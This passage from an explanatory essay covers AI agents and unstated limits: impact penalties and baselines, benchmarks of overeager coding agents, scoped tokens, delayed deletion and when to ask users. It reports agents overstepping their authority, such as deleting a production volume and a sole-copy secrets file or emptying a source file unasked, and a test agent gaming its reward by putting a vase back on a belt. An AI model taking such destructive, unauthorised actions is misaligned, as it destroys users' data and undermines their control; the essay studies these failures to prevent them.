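The calculation assumes that the agent knows what is on the volume. If it wrongly believes that the volume belongs only to staging, it predicts that deletion won't affect reservations or backups. The penalty for deletion falls to 1, its score rises to about 0.97, and the agent deletes the volume. Even if the agent allows a 10 percent chance that the volume holds production data, deletion still scores higher than the alternative, 0.91 to 0.87. That chance would have to reach about 19 percent to change the agent's choice. So the method helps the agent account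 for what ought to stay unchanged, but it can't correct a false belief about what will stay unchanged.

### Choosing a baseline

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Two obvious alternatives to this baseline give the agent strange incentives.

One possible baseline is the starting state. PocketOS's database changes whenever someone books a car, so an agent that loses points for any difference from that state has a reason to block new bookings. In one of the test worlds, an agent with this baseline interfered with a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

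Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This allows for new bookings, but it fails in a test where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

Comparing each action with doing nothing from the current situation avoids both problems. An agent that planned ahead with this baseline passed all five tests, while an ordinary agent with no penalty failed three. But the baseline treats doing nothing as safe. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop moving. An agent halfway through moving a database to another server may not be able to stop safely either.

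The test worlds were tiny grids, and calculating Q values for a real company's computer systems would be impractical. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty for language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They use scores from other evaluators, such as smaller models, and adjust λ according to how often the agent's actions turn out badly.

### How agents handle unstated limits

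*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of unstated conditions directly, by giving agents the same requests with and without a block of text describing what they were allowed to touch. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never exceeded its authority with the block, but did so 17.1 percent of the time without it. The reported significance level is consistent with 13 scenarios out of 76, a small sample. But in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, removing the block raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model the researchers could compare.

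In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, but another, named .env.old, holds the only copy of the passwords for a production system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The name .env.old suggests a leftover, so a hurried person might have deleted that file too. If learning had eliminated the qualification problem, leaving the limits unstated should have made little difference.

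Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, tested 13 models on 240 tasks in banking, healthcare and smart homes. They removed the safety steps from each request. For example, "create a user and grant them access" omits the instruction to verify the user first. A program then checked whether the model had completed the task and followed the rules.

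In the smart home tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 75 percent of the time when the request listed the ordinary steps and 28 percent when it gave only the goal. Neither version mentioned the safety steps. The prompt included the full regulations, so the models only had to apply the rules, as with the car wash. Ordinary programming mistakes also contributed to the drop, so not all of it reflects safety failures.

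An agent can also complete its task and still cause damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly modified coding tasks, each with one test for the task and another for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another, without appending the same content again if someone runs it twice. One solution met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user hadn't asked to change.

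Four frontier agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95 percent of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37 percent without causing the harm in question. As with SaliTrap, these rates don't represent everyday use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused the harm. But they show that checking only for the requested result can miss most of the damage, and that stronger agents still cause harm on many of the same tasks.

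### Making deletions reversible

Railway's 48-hour delay protects against mistakes without anyone having to predict their causes. It would work the same way whether an agent misread a volume's name or an engineer clicked the wrong button.

Delaying deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. PocketOS's customers noticed at once, but an emptied source file might go unnoticed for months if the program's tests still pass. A delay also doesn't undo what happens in the meantime, such as a Saturday without reservations, and many actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone at all. And a user who needs to erase leaked personal data immediately has to wait.

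Another approach is to make the agent's assumption true. If the agent has a token that works only in staging, it can't delete production data even if it confuses the two. Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered narrower tokens but hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Crane had complained that no such tokens existed. After the Lemkin incident, Replit likewise began separating development databases from production ones automatically. These restrictions bring the agent's environment closer to a closed world, but they also prevent the agent from fixing a real fault in production.

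### Checking and asking

An agent could instead check its assumptions. Looking up which service used the volume would probably have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, and it would have taken seconds. But it is hard to choose the right checks in advance, and an agent that tried to check everything would never act, like the robot that never leaves the garage. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that guidelines and purpose-built tools reduced coding agents' misbehaviour by up to 52 percent without harming task performance. Even in the best case, about half of the misbehaviour remained.

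An agent that asks the user relies on a person to supply the missing condition. Qu and colleagues found that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, exceeded its authority in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. Three less restrictive agents did so in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs. Since the same model could behave very differently in different agents, much of the difference seems to come from the software around the model. But these rates don't depend on whether the agent finished its task, so they don't measure how much useful work the questions prevented.

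A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an action destroys something valuable, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user would always catch the mistake, the agent should ask when:

p × L > c

Suppose a bad deletion destroys 30 hours of work, or 1,800 minutes, and asking the user first takes one minute. The agent should then ask whenever the chance that the deletion is bad is above 1 in 1,800, so even 99.9 percent confidence that it's safe isn't enough to skip the question. For a scratch file that takes five minutes to recreate, the agent should ask only if that chance is above 20 percent.

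An agent that wrongly takes a condition for granted will set p too low and won't ask. Requiring confirmation for every permanent deletion, however confident the agent is, is therefore safer. But if 999 of every 1,000 deletions are harmless, the user will answer 999 unnecessary questions for each useful one and may start approving requests without reading them. This is the practical drawback of over-activation, and an agent that asks about everything isn't much use for unattended work.

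The wording of the question matters too. If the agent had asked Crane whether it could delete a staging volume, he might well have agreed, because the question would have contained the same false assumption as the command. Crane wants Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name, and to warn users when a volume is in use. A warning that the volume held the live reservations would have given him the fact he needed, and Railway's server was better placed than the agent to provide it.
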